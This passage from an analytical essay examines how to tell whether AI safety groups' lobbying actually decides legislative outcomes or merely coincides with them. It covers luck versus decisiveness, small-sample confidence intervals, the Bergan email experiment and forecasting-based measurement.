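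This rules out random chance, but not luck in Barry's sense. Dür and colleagues themselves argue that the Commission wants a steady output of regulation, which expands its role, and that citizen groups gain because they want regulation too. A citizen group could share in that gain without lobbying at all. Systematic luck would therefore produce the kind of pattern offered as evidence against luck. AI safety groups could likewise gain without lobbying in any legislature that had already decided to regulate.

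With only a few laws, even random chance is hard to exclude. Imagine a safety group that wins seven of ten issues. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing the uncertainty in a percentage from a small sample, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of wins, n is the number of issues, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 40 to 89 per cent, so seven wins out of ten are compatible with an underlying success rate of either 45 or 85 per cent.

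The interval easily includes the 60 per cent that Barry's formula counts as luck in the invented campaign. If the group had not lobbied and each issue still had a 60 per cent chance of going its way, it would have won seven or more of the ten about 38 per cent of the time. A researcher would need about 180 independent issues to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 70 per cent success rate from a known baseline of 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the researcher also had to estimate the baseline by comparing lobbied issues with others, they would need about 360 of each. Dür and colleagues studied 112 issues in all.

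These calculations assume the issues are independent. They are not when legislators trade one clause for another or New York copies California. If the ten issues contain only as much information as five independent ones, the interval widens to roughly 30 to 93 per cent. Adding a second safety group with the same demands doesn't narrow the interval, because both groups won and lost on the same decisions.

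### Experiments and larger samples

Researchers can measure decisiveness directly in an experiment by lobbying some legislators at random and leaving the others alone. In a search of the academic literature, Animal Ask found 16 studies that estimated how often lobbying succeeds, of which 14 were observational and two experimental. Success rates in the observational studies clustered around 50 per cent. Animal Ask suspects this is because most disputes have a winner and a loser, in which case the average is weak evidence of whether lobbying works.

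Only one of the 16 studies isolated the effect of lobbying. In that experiment, published by Daniel Bergan in 2009, an anti-smoking coalition emailed 72 New Hampshire legislators about a bill on smoke-free workplaces and sent no emails to a control group of 71 others. The columns below show the share of each group that supported the bill.

| Vote | Not emailed | Emailed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
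| On setting the bill aside | 48% | 62% | 14 points |
| On passing the bill | 42% | 50% | 8 points |

In Barry's terms, the result among legislators who received no email reflects the coalition's luck, and the difference estimates the emails' decisiveness. Calculated from these percentages alone, each difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true effect could be zero. The other experiment asked 399 state legislators how they would respond to an imaginary email, and about a third said they would vote for the bill. It had no control group, so nobody can tell how many would have done so anyway.

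A safety group could run a similar experiment by choosing at random which state legislators receive its briefing on an AI bill. This would measure the effect of one briefing on votes, but not the effect of the group's work with the bill's author before the vote, which is where co-sponsors may have most of their influence.

Animal Ask concludes that the published estimates are too weak to predict what a campaign will achieve, and suggests exploring expert judgement and panels of forecasters with strong records. For AI bills, forecasters could give two probabilities before the vote, one assuming that a safety group campaigns and one assuming that it stays out. The difference would be a direct estimate of the group's decisiveness, made before anyone could adjust it to fit the result. For bills on which the group did campaign, researchers could check only the first forecast, because they would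 never see what happened to the same bill without the campaign.

Dür is more hopeful about measuring influence. He argues that the difficulty "should not be exaggerated" and that the task resembles other attempts to establish causes. His hope depends partly on collecting data on many randomly chosen issues. A study of four prominent laws cannot do this, but a study of state bills could, since state legislatures considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 12 per cent of them.

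That 12 per cent would be a poor estimate of luck for any particular bill. Animal Ask studied what makes animal bills succeed in two Australian parliaments and found that every government bill had passed and every bill from other members had failed. American legislatures have weaker party discipline, but a bill's chances there may also depend heavily on who introduces it. A study of state AI bills would have to compare bills with similar sponsors in similar legislatures before crediting a safety group with any difference in outcomes.
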